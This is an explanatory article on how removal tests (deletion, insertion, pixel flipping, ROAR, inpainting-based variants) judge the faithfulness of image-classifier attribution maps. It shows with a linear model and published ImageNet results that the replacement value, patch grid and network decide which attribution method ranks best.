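# Why an explanation method can look faithful on one evaluation and fail on another: replacement strategy, patch grid and cropping

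## How an explanation is tested by removing parts of the image

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "cow". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph got its label. One way to explain a prediction is to use an attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its importance for that prediction. Its output, the attribution map, usually appears as a heatmap over the picture.

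*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, detected a cow. The paper's importance map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep. A developer who trusts that map knows what to fix, but different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, so somebody has to decide which map to trust. The usual check is to remove the parts of the image that a map marks as important and see whether the prediction changes.

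### Eight common attribution methods

The simplest method is the saliency map, or plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and used its absolute value as the pixel's importance. A pixel scores high if a tiny change in its value would change the class score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, much as a feature's contribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its value.

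A gradient can miss a feature that raised the output from 0 to 1, because the gradient is zero where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method moves in small steps from a reference image, often black, to the real image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The scores then add up to the difference in output between the two images.

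*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels while keeping the total constant. Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It sums the grids of activations inside a convolutional network, weighting each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it.

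The remaining three methods don't need access to the inside of the network. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the image into superpixels (small regions of similar colour), switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Shapley values are calculated by adding the parts to a reference image one at a time and averaging how much each part changes the output over all possible orders. All three methods show the network images with parts missing, so each requires a choice of what a missing part looks like. The reference image in integrated gradients is the same kind of choice.

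### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map that highlights the goldfish in a picture of a goldfish looks right to a person, but it may not show what the network relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. As an example of the danger, the paper describes a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a medical example in which a heatmap suggests that a network has found a lesion, but altering the highlighted region barely changes the prediction.

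Testing a map against outlines that people have drawn around objects can penalise a correct map. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly marks the road would then lose points. Bach and colleagues found an example in handwritten digits. For a "3", the map gave some of its highest scores to blank paper at the left, where an "8" would have strokes. When they inverted high-scoring blank pixels, the network's score for "3" dropped fast, so the blank area did affect the network's output, although an outline of the digit would have marked those scores as errors.

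Asking people to judge the maps does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no ground truth for what was important to a model. Researchers therefore rely on proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations for language models, warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

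### The removal test, step by step

If the parts of the image with high scores mattered, removing them should lower the output. The removal test checks this for one image and one map as follows.

1. Resize the image file, cut out the central square and normalise the colour values. The result is the model input, typically 224 pixels a side.
2. Divide the model input into patches. Squares of 16 pixels a side give a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches.
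3. Average the map's scores within each patch, so that every patch has one number.
4. Sort the patches from the highest number to the lowest.
5. Replace the next patch on the list, or the next few, with some filling.
6. Run the model on the altered image and record its output for the original class.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6, leaving earlier replacements in place, until nothing of the image remains. Then average the recorded outputs.

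The evaluator does this for many images and averages again.

Choices in three of the steps can change the result. In step 1, the network receives only a crop of the image file, and the map and the patches have to refer to that same crop. Step 2 sets the patch grid, which determines the size, shape and position of each group of pixels removed together. Step 5 needs a replacement strategy, the rule for filling in the removed pixels.

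Papers run this test differently. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) removes individual pixels in steps of 502, which is 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replace squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stop after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. Poolpol and colleagues record the output in steps of 5% and compare several removal methods, including one that drops patches from a transformer's computation without painting over them. "Fill with zero" is ambiguous, because zero is black in the raw image but the average colour after the usual normalisation.

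Four patches are enough to show the arithmetic. The network's output for the intact picture is 0.90. Methods A and B rank the patches differently, and the output falls as follows.

| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Method B's order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Both rows begin with the intact picture and end with the fully replaced one, so they can differ only in between. Method A's order places the patches that the network depended on earlier, so its average is lower and it is the more faithful of the two by this test. Some papers compute the score differently, but A still does better here. Samek and colleagues average the drop from the starting value, which gives 0.55 for A and 0.39 for B, where higher is better. The area under the curve by the trapezoidal rule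 is about 0.32 for A and 0.52 for B, where lower is better.

Replacing patches in any order eventually lowers the network's output, so evaluators compare each method's score with the score of a random order. If a method does no better than random, this test gives no evidence that its ranking reflects anything about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this type assume the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Images can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish and either one is enough for the label. Replacing one leaves the output high, so a map that correctly marks both gets no credit until the second is replaced too. Some related tests do not remove parts in order of importance. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists several that perturb parts of the input and measure how well the changes in output correlate with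 the explanation's scores.

### Two curves under many names

Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 as pixel flipping. They used black-and-white digits, where removing a pixel could mean reversing its colour. Samek and colleagues extended it the same year to regions of colour photographs and called the removal order "most relevant first", or MoRF. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test its most common current name, deletion, and paired it with a second test, insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scored parts first. With a good map, the output recovers early, so a higher average output is better.

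Insertion gives the same score as removing patches from least to most important. If the four patches of the example are numbered 1 to 4, from most to least important according to method A, then in insertion the network receives an image with every patch removed, then patch 1, then patches 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and finally the whole image. Removing the least important patches first produces the same five images in reverse order. The score is an average over these images, so their order does not affect it. The many test names in the literature therefore refer to only two different curves.

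| | Most important parts removed first | Least important parts removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Names | deletion, pixel flipping, MoRF, most influential first (MIF), positive perturbation | insertion (run in reverse), least relevant first (LeRF), least influential first (LIF), negative perturbation |
| Related measure for text | comprehensiveness | sufficiency |
| A faithful map gives | a low average output | a high average output |

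The identity holds only if both tests use the same filling, but Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted regions to a constant value and began insertion from a blurred image. They used blur for insertion because a classifier can mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, and a blurred canvas has no such sharp edges. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in the blurred detail of a small region from its surroundings, so too little is removed. Their insertion score is therefore the mirror image of removing the least important regions first with blur, not with the constant value they used for deletion.

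The names of these tests can be misleading. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports deletion and insertion alongside "positive" and "negative" perturbation, which it measures by accuracy over the whole set of images instead of the output for each image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses "pixel deletion" to mean removing the least relevant pixels first, where a higher score is better. Anyone who mistook this for ordinary deletion would read the ranking in reverse. Several papers also subtract one curve's score from the other's, and the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is one such score.

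A map can do well on one curve and badly on the other. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, using a network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves. On deletion, where lower is better, the two scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 of a random order, yet both beat the random order on insertion. The paper's explanation is that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence behind. This is reasonable, and it is the same as the goldfish problem. But a random order also scatters small holes across the leaf, and the speckled picture may itself confuse the network, which would improve the random order's deletion score. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated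 Data* (2026), by contrast, Grad-CAM beat the random order on both curves, with 0.081 against 0.211 on deletion and 0.888 against 0.605 on insertion.

### Images unlike the training data

The speckled leaf is an example of a general difficulty called the out-of-distribution problem. A network learns from ordinary photographs, which don't have grey squares in them. When the output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the oddity of the picture. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), replacing the bird in a photograph with random noise lowered the output from 0.44 to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. Taken literally, this means the background mattered more than the bird. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly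 labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the output on such inputs depends partly on chance factors, such as the random numbers used to start training. A filling can also fail by removing nothing. Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a grey box, which would hide a flower, doesn't hide a grey road.

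Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Much usable information had therefore survived, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy must have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

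Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which trains new networks on the damaged images for each attribution method and each amount of removal, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. Many popular methods then did no better than removing parts of the image in a random order. ROAR takes a lot of computation, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets. A more serious objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one that made the prediction.

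Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label. Removing the other twelve first quickly reduced the original model's performance but not that of the retrained models, which they took as evidence for retraining. But all sixteen features shared a common noise term, and a linear model can use the twelve to subtract that noise from the four. If the original model did this, it did depend on the twelve, and the test without retraining correctly detected that dependence. ROAR is better suited to finding which features are unnecessary once a model is retrained.

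Retraining also has its own bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps in ways that cannot add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They traced this to an advantage for blurry masks. Sridhar and colleagues use less computation than retraining by leaving the network unchanged and fitting a small linear correction to its outputs on masked images, which reduces the skew towards classes such as "healthy".

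Most evaluators still keep the network fixed and choose a filling for the removed parts of the image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried several fillings on medical images, where a dark or empty region can be a diagnostic sign. The results changed with the filling, and the paper found no clear criterion for preferring one filling over another. It concluded that removal tests were not a meaningful measure of attribution quality in that setting.

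## A linear model and an ImageNet classifier: the replacement value decides which method wins

Nobody knows the correct order for removing the parts of a photograph, so a poor deletion score may be due to the attribution map or the replacement value. We can separate these causes in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, because we can derive the removal order with the lowest possible deletion score. Both that order and the attribution method that finds it depend on the replacement value.

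### The best order in a linear model

A linear model with n features computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x values are the input (pixel intensities, for example), the w values are the weights and b is a constant. Replacing feature i by some value rᵢ changes its term from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢrᵢ. The output therefore falls by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

This drop is the same whether feature i is removed first or last, because the features of a linear model do not interact. The independence assumption of removal tests therefore holds exactly here.

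Deletion adds up the outputs recorded after each removal. The drop from the first feature lowers all n of these outputs, the drop from the second lowers n − 1 of them, and the drop from the last lowers only one. The total is therefore

n·f(x) − [n·(first drop) + (n − 1)·(second drop) + … + 1·(last drop)].

The total is smallest when the largest drops are paired with the largest multipliers. This follows from the rearrangement inequality: if you multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add the products, the sum is greatest when both lists are in the same order. So no attribution method can do better than removing features in descending order of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

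In this setting, insertion adds no information beyond deletion if both tests use the same replacement values. After k steps, the deletion output is f(x) minus the first k drops, and the insertion output is f(r), the output for the fully replaced input, plus the same k drops. The two outputs always add up to f(x) + f(r), so a method that wins at deletion also wins at insertion.

A linear model with weights (3, 1, 2) and b = 0 maps the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) to 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.5. Saliency ranks the features by weight alone, so the removal order is 1, 3, 2. Gradient times input ranks them by their contributions to that sum, so the removal order is 3, 2, 1.

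With a replacement value of 0, the order from gradient times input gives outputs of 1.5, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 2.1. The saliency order gives 1.9, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 2.8, so gradient times input wins with the lower total. With a replacement value of −1, the same two orders give totals of −8.9 and −11.2, so saliency wins. With 0.5, neither method finds the best order, and saliency finds the worst one.

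| Replacement value | Drop for features 1, 2, 3 | Best order | Gradient times input | Saliency | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | 3, 2, 1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 3.6, 1.9, 3.0 | 1, 3, 2 | −8.9 | −11.2 | −11.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.9, 0.4, 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The model, the input and the two maps are the same in every row. The replacement values are plausible, since after the usual normalisation 0 is the average colour and −1 is a darker one. In the last row, replacing feature 1 raises the output because 0.5 is larger than the original 0.2 and the weight is positive. Replacing feature 3 changes nothing because its value was already 0.5, much as covering a grey road with a grey box barely changes an image.

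Integrated gradients can match the last column in every row. In a linear model the gradient is constant along the path from the reference to the input, so the method scores feature i as wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its reference value. If the reference equals the replacement value, this score is exactly the drop in output from replacing the feature, so ranking features by it gives the best order. Other references don't guarantee the best order. With a reference of 0, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input, and it loses to saliency when the test fills with −1. With a reference of −1, it ranks features in the same order as saliency, and it loses to gradient times input when the test fills with 0.

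Deep networks are not linear, so a method is not guaranteed to win when its reference value matches the test's replacement value. Matching may still help, so a careful evaluation reports both values. In *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for the image network VMamba, the two values differ. The method uses noise images as references, while the test fills removed pixels with the mean colour and, in a second analysis, with blur. The comparison includes integrated gradients with a mean-colour reference and with the new method's noise references.

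### Two propositions about the best method

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in general form with a linear model. Its first proposition is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. Occlusion replaces one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls.

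The proof derives the score each method gives a feature in a linear model. Occlusion gives wᵢxᵢ. RISE gives a constant plus half of wᵢxᵢ, because each of the other features is visible in half of the random masks. All four methods therefore rank the features in the same order, and this order is the best by the rearrangement inequality.

The proposition is correct, but three of the four methods have their own replacement value, which the proof sets to zero. Occlusion with a replacement value of −1 would rank the features by wᵢ(xᵢ + 1), and the same change would affect RISE and integrated gradients. The result therefore depends partly on these methods using the same replacement value as the test, and would not hold if they used a different one.

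The second proposition concerns noise. Here removing a feature means adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it. Picard and colleagues state that saliency and SmoothGrad then reach the lowest deletion score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, which in a linear model gives the plain gradient again. (They use the gradient with its sign, not its absolute value, but the two agree in the example above, where all weights are positive.)

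The order in this proposition appears to be reversed. The added noise averages 0.5, so "removing" feature i raises the expected output by 0.5wᵢ. The feature with the largest positive weight raises it most and should be removed last, but saliency ranks it first. In the example, the expected outputs total 14.5 in saliency's order (4.0, 5.0 and 5.5) and 12.5 in the opposite order (3.0, 4.0 and 5.5). The proof correctly derives a sum that the best order must minimise, but then sorts the weights in descending order, which maximises it. The proposition would hold as printed if the noise had a negative average. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected score.

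The best order under additive noise still depends only on the weights, not on the pixel values, so there is no special reason to consider gradient times input correct. The table above shows with constant values that the choice of replacement decides which method is optimal, so this broader conclusion does not depend on the second proposition.

The proposition also doesn't apply to the noise in the paper's own experiments, which replaces the original pixels instead of being added to them. In a linear model, replacing a feature with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with 0.5, so the effect again depends on the original pixel values.

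### Eleven fillings on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then turned to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 validation images, using eleven different fillings in total.

| Type of filling | Fillings |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero, a random colour, the mean colour of the dataset, the median colour of the dataset, the mean colour of the image |
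| Noise | uniform noise, normally distributed noise |
| Shuffled pixels | pixels from anywhere in the image, pixels from nearby |
| Altered frequencies | scrambled magnitudes, scrambled phases |

The last row uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position.

The ranking of methods by deletion score depended heavily on the replacement value, so an evaluator could favour a method by choosing a replacement value that suits it. Rankings can exaggerate these changes, because two methods with nearly equal scores may swap places after a tiny change. But people evaluating a new method usually report such a ranking, often with only one replacement value.

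Insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings in a comparison that covered all eleven fillings and 14,000 explanations. Deletion and insertion always agree in a linear model, so the difference must come from how a deep network responds to altered images. To investigate, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training images, using the distance between the network's internal activations for that image and the nearest activations for a training image.

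By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever map moves the network away from the fully replaced starting image in the fewest steps, and that much the same methods do this whatever the replacement value. If they are right, the stable ranking is no more trustworthy than the unstable one, since it mainly reflects how the network handles out-of-distribution images.

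The contrast between the two tests comes partly from the shapes of their curves. A good deletion curve falls quickly, so most of its total comes from the first few images, which are nearly intact. In the previous section's four-patch example, the outputs for method A add up to 1.75, and 1.40 of that (80%) comes from the intact picture and the picture with one patch replaced. A good insertion curve rises early and stays high, so its total is spread over many images that still contain a lot of filling.

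The 80% figures explain a method's score better than its ranking. The intact image adds the same amount to every method's total, so it doesn't affect how they rank. Deletion rankings may therefore depend on unfamiliar images more than the totals suggest.

The problem also appeared on a vision transformer, tested with nine fillings and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion depended more on the filling than it had there, though still less than deletion did. The ranking from SRG, which combines the two tests, also changed with the filling.

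### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a filling to remove the information in the region while keeping the image close to the network's training data. They measured removal by how far the network's logits (the class scores before they are converted into probabilities) fell, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing fillings did well on both. Those that removed more information also produced images farther from the training data.

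They also tested images that contained only filling, the kind of image on which every deletion curve ends and every insertion curve begins. Such an image should not favour any class, but the ResNet50 confidently predicted one for most of the eight fillings in this test. A network trained on photographs may treat a grey or black surface as evidence for something, even though it looks empty to a person.

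Their remedy is to let the network define what counts as empty. They search for an image that produces activations of zero in the network's penultimate layer. The last layer then has nothing to work with except its own constant terms. To keep the image from degenerating into meaningless high-contrast noise, they fix its Fourier magnitudes at the average for the dataset and adjust only the phases. In symbols, they look for phases φ that minimise

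‖g(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²,

where g is the network up to the penultimate layer, r is the fixed set of magnitudes and F⁻¹ turns magnitudes and phases back into an image. They did this for nine networks and obtained very different images, which suggests that no single filling is empty for all of them.

In their tests, this model-specific filling removed more information than the usual fillings while staying closer to the training data. But the comparison favours it, because the search optimises nearly the same things that the two measures assess. Activations of zero keep the logits low and limit the distance to the nearest training image. The search also controls only the image that consists wholly of filling. A photograph with half of its patches taken from that image is a different input, and the network may not treat those patches as empty. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may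 not find the best image. A better trade-off between the two measures also does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

### Inpainting as a replacement

Another possible remedy is inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole in an image with plausible content. Ideally, the result is an ordinary photograph without the removed object.

Researchers first used the idea to improve attribution methods. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) introduced FIDO, a method that searches for important pixels while a generative model fills in the others. FIDO's maps beat those of an earlier method in a removal test, but that test also filled in pixels with a generative model, so it may have favored FIDO for the reasons seen in the linear model. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using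 generative models*, added an inpainter to three existing methods and reported better deletion scores for all three on ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses inpainting in the test itself. The inpainting is meant to turn the marked region into evidence for the classifier's second choice, not to restore the background. The test runs as follows for one image and one map.

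1. Average the map within patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the top 10% of the patches.
2. Let the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint these patches, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt.
3. Run the classifier on the new image. If its first choice is not the class named in the prompt, the score for this step is 0.
4. If it is, compute a new attribution map for that class. The score is the share of this map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted patches or where the original image already showed evidence for the class.
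5. Repeat with larger shares of the original image, up to 50%.

A higher score is better. Counting only changes to one particular class filters out many accidental changes. With the usual fillings, the classifier may label a damaged photograph "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", and an ordinary removal test would count this as a success for the map.

Stable Diffusion cannot generate every ImageNet class, so Cohen and colleagues first used it to make 20 pictures of each. They kept a class if the classifier recognised at least half of its pictures. This left 661 classes for the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for a vision transformer. A fourth classifier, based on the older AlexNet, only distinguished cats from dogs.

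They mainly compared attribution methods with random maps, because a test that gives both nearly the same score is of little use. For each test, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far the average method's score was from the random map's.

| Filling | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
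| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Inpainting towards the second choice | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Inpainting separated the methods from the random map better than the other replacements did on the three convolutional networks, and by a wide margin on AlexNet. On the vision transformer, blur did slightly better than inpainting, and the mean colour did almost as well.

A large distance from random is desirable, but it can arise for reasons other than faithfulness. A random map selects scattered patches, and a generator can hardly produce a convincing animal in them. A map with one compact region gives the generator room for a whole object. Cohen and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion does poorly with isolated pixels, so they average over patches, and the test worked less well without this step.

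The same issue complicates Cohen and colleagues' most striking change in ranking. For the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranks first on the three older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranks first on the inpainting test. They suspect that the older tests overrate SmoothGrad because its scattered maps produce strange images. This is plausible, but the inpainting test may underrate SmoothGrad because scattered patches are harder to repaint. We can't tell from the rankings alone which test is more biased.

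Step 4 raises a different concern because it makes a method's score depend partly on a second map from the same method. Without this step, the methods' scores were closer together. Some of the separation between methods therefore comes from how well each method's two maps fit together, not from whether the first map was right about the original prediction.

Cohen and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps from cases where their inpainting test and an older test ranked different methods first. Across 656 responses, the 22 participants overwhelmingly chose the map that the inpainting test had ranked first, which is evidence that those maps look plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the model.

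Repainting a region adds evidence as well as removing it. If the generator paints a convincing cat on an empty lawn, the classifier may switch to "cat" even though the lawn did not influence its first prediction. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond this point the generator often succeeds by adding another object. This could also happen with smaller regions, and step 4 would not catch it because the new evidence would lie inside the repainted patches.

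### When the inpainter puts the evidence back

An inpainter without a prompt has the opposite problem. It fills the hole based on what surrounds it, so it may restore what the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies and wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the test removes it, the inpainter fills the hole with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the faithful map gets a poor score. If a misleading map marks the dog, the inpainter replaces the dog with snow, which gives the classifier more of the evidence it relies on.

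So this kind of filling works only if the classifier ignores the background, and an explanation should help reveal whether it does. In another of their examples, one map selects random pixels and the other selects a structured region. The inpainter reconstructs almost the same picture in both cases, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores. Cohen and colleagues' prompt makes the inpainter less likely to simply restore what was removed, but it also adds new evidence.

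*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) avoids free completion by generating a counterpart of the whole image in another class, then copying the marked features from the counterpart into the original. This shows which features distinguish the two classes. A feature that both classes share stays in place, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to test a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They took photographs in which the network had found seals and painted over the seals with ice or water. The network then found no seals in 36 of the 44 photographs. When they pasted the original seals onto generated backgrounds, including offices and cities, the network missed them in only 42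 of 660 pictures. Together, these results suggest that the network relies mostly on the seals, and the snow objection is weakest in such cases.

Replacing the seals with boats worked much less well. The inpainter produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and in the other 24 it removed the seal without adding a boat. The network detected half of these boats as seals. In one case, two replacements looked similar, but the network detected nothing in one and gave a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues add that the results depend on the outline of the mask and on the generator's settings, including its random seed. They recommend using the technique selectively because of the computation it requires. A removal test on thousands of images, with many steps for each, would multiply that computation.

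Repeating the test with another inpainter reduces the risk that a result depends on one generator's biases, though it doesn't help if both generators put the snow back. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to find out which ones mattered most to people and to 19 models that describe images. Because the inpainter's biases about what belongs in a scene might have influenced the results, the study recreated all its altered images with a second inpainter of a different type. The gap between people and models remained.

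### Detectors of AI-generated images

Inpainting is unsuitable for testing explanations of a classifier that detects AI-generated images. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, where a forged picture can win a refund. They wanted to know which attribution maps could support its classifications. They could not fill in removed regions with a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, because it would add the traces that the network was trained to detect. Replacing a region that looked AI-generated would then leave the picture looking as AI-generated as before, or more so.

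The traces can reach parts of the picture that nobody edited. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, point out that common inpainting models compress the whole image with an autoencoder and then reconstruct it, which slightly changes every pixel. When they passed real photographs through the autoencoder without editing them, one detector labelled 91% of them as fake, compared with 1% of the originals. Pasting the original pixels back around an inpainted region largely solves this part of the problem, and only 11% of such composites were labelled fake. But the pixels inside the region still come from the generator.

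Kuturin and colleagues instead mainly used blur to replace image regions. They compared 17 maps, including two simple controls that ignore the detector, with a random map. For each map, they measured the average drop in the detector's output as they replaced the highest-scored regions. Twelve maps clearly beat the random one on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight did on 60 fully generated images. RISE and occlusion led on both sets, and no Grad-CAM variant had a clear advantage on either.

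These results depended on the detector. An earlier version labeled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its output was almost constant and there was little for a map to explain. No map clearly beat the random one on those photographs.

With this earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues also changed the filling from blur to the mean colour. With blur, three methods of their own, which score connected regions instead of squares, had done worse than the random map by 0.76 to 1.06 on average. With the mean colour, they did better than the random map by 0.78 to 2.36. The mean-colour test covered only 120 of the original 368 photographs, but the different sample does not explain the reversal, because the three methods also did worse than the random map on those 120 with blur.

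The reversal matches what the linear model predicts, but it is weak evidence. With the mean colour as the filling, all the confidence intervals include zero, and a handful of photographs dominate the averages. The method with the largest average advantage beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on their better detector, so the lead of RISE and occlusion there was measured only with blur, which their version of occlusion also uses to compute its maps.

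## Forty removal settings on ImageNet, and a score meant to make them agree

The comparisons so far mostly changed only the filling in the removal test. An evaluator also chooses how many patches to divide the image into, whether to remove the highest- or lowest-ranked patches first, and which network to test. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, varied these choices together in forty settings and found that the ranking of attribution methods often changed. They proposed a score, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), meant to give much the same ranking in every setting.

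### An earlier warning from small images

Four years earlier, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) had asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* whether removal tests give repeatable results. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the network. They removed up to 100 single pixels from each of 10,000 test images and filled the gaps with either the mean colour or random colours.

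When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour as the filling, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, both fill colours gave the same ranking, but the order was reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best, and gradient times input came last.

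Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to replacing removed pixels with the mean colour. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and painting these areas in the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Painting over an outline changes its contrast but leaves it visible. An edge detector's map can therefore do well when the lowest-scored pixels are removed first, even though it doesn't depend on the network.

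They also measured how consistent the ranking was across images, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48. Without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had raised the agreement, the highest was 0.37, and random colours lowered alpha in that version of the test to 0.13.

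When alpha is low, a method's average over 10,000 images is little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular image. A low alpha doesn't prove that the test is noisy, since the best method may really differ from image to image. The study covers only one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong.

### Five fillings, four patch counts and two networks

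Blücher and colleagues worked with ImageNet photographs and five fillings, ranging from a single colour to a modern generative model.

| Filling | What goes into a removed patch |
|---|---|
| Mean colour | the average colour of the dataset |
| Training image | pixels from a randomly chosen training photograph |
| Histogram | a single colour drawn from those in the image |
| Simple inpainting | colours continued inward from the surrounding pixels |
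| Diffusion inpainting | content that a diffusion model generates to fit the surroundings |

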